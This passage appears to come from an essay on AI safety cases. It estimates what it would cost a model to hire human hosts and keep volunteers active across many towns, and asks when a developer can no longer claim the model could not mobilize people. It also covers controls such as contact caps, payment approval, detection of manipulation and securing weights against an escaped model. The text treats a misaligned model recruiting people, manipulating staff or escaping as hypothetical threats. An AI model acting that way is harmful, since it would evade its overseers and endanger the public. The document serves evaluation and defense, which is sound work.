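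The model's need for a human host adds little reassurance, because any model with some money could hire one. A host for 60 hours at $25 an hour costs $1,500. Adding the $540 that the model spent in each town gives $2,040, or $340 for each person still active, which is less than the organizer's $400.

The number of towns changes the result more. If the model ran the same campaign in 100 towns, for around $204,000, it would have about 600 active volunteers, as many as 50 competent organizers would have. The developer could no longer claim that the model was unable to produce hundreds of small, separate acts. The developer could still claim that the model was unable to carry out a secret plan that needs 20 people in one place, since the model would have only about six volunteers in each town. The model would have only two per town if it met opposition, as a harmful plan probably would.

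*The elite rule.* Suppose the best organizer the testers can find keeps 40 people and the model keeps 6, or 15% of that. The claim easily holds. It would still hold if the model became six times better and kept 36 people per town, three times what a competent organizer manages. A developer could then still assert that the model couldn't mobilize people while it ran larger groups than almost anyone in the town.

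For this model, a sensible developer would give up premise 5 wherever the model has staff to direct, and for open plans that consist of many small acts. The developer could keep the premise for now for plans that need a lasting, secret group. The profile doesn't cover three specialists with a grudge, so that kind of plan would need its own test.

### What a developer should say once the threshold is passed

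Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer claim that people wouldn't help it. If the safety case relied on that claim to rule out a plan for causing a catastrophe, its conclusion no longer follows for that plan, and the developer should say so plainly. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe, because the plan might also need technical work that neither the model nor anyone it could recruit can do.

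OpenAI's handling of Astra's cybersecurity results offers a precedent. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would involve government agencies and outside testers. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the level. A developer could likewise distinguish a model that has equalled competent organizers from one that might have, and take precautions in both cases.

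The safety case then has to rely on other claims. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* proposes controlling a model that might manipulate its developer's staff by detecting suspicious conversations, limiting how the model can shape the information people receive, and training people to resist. A developer could extend these controls to mobilization by looking for related requests to many people, capping how many strangers a model may contact, and requiring a human to approve every hire and payment. These measures would do little about a model that had already escaped, so securing the model's weights would become more important.

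A developer could also argue that the model wouldn't try. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists such claims, including that the model consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm. Dassanayake and colleagues consider most current evidence for trustworthiness insufficient, so a developer whose inability claim fails shouldn't simply assert that the model is trustworthy instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

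A public statement should name the model version, the test, the human baseline and the plans affected. After one more upgrade, the statement for the imaginary model might read: "In twelve towns, this model kept as many volunteers working as competent human organizers did. We no longer claim that it could not get people to help it. We have limited whom it can contact and what it can spend, and we will not let it recruit anyone until outside testers have checked those limits."
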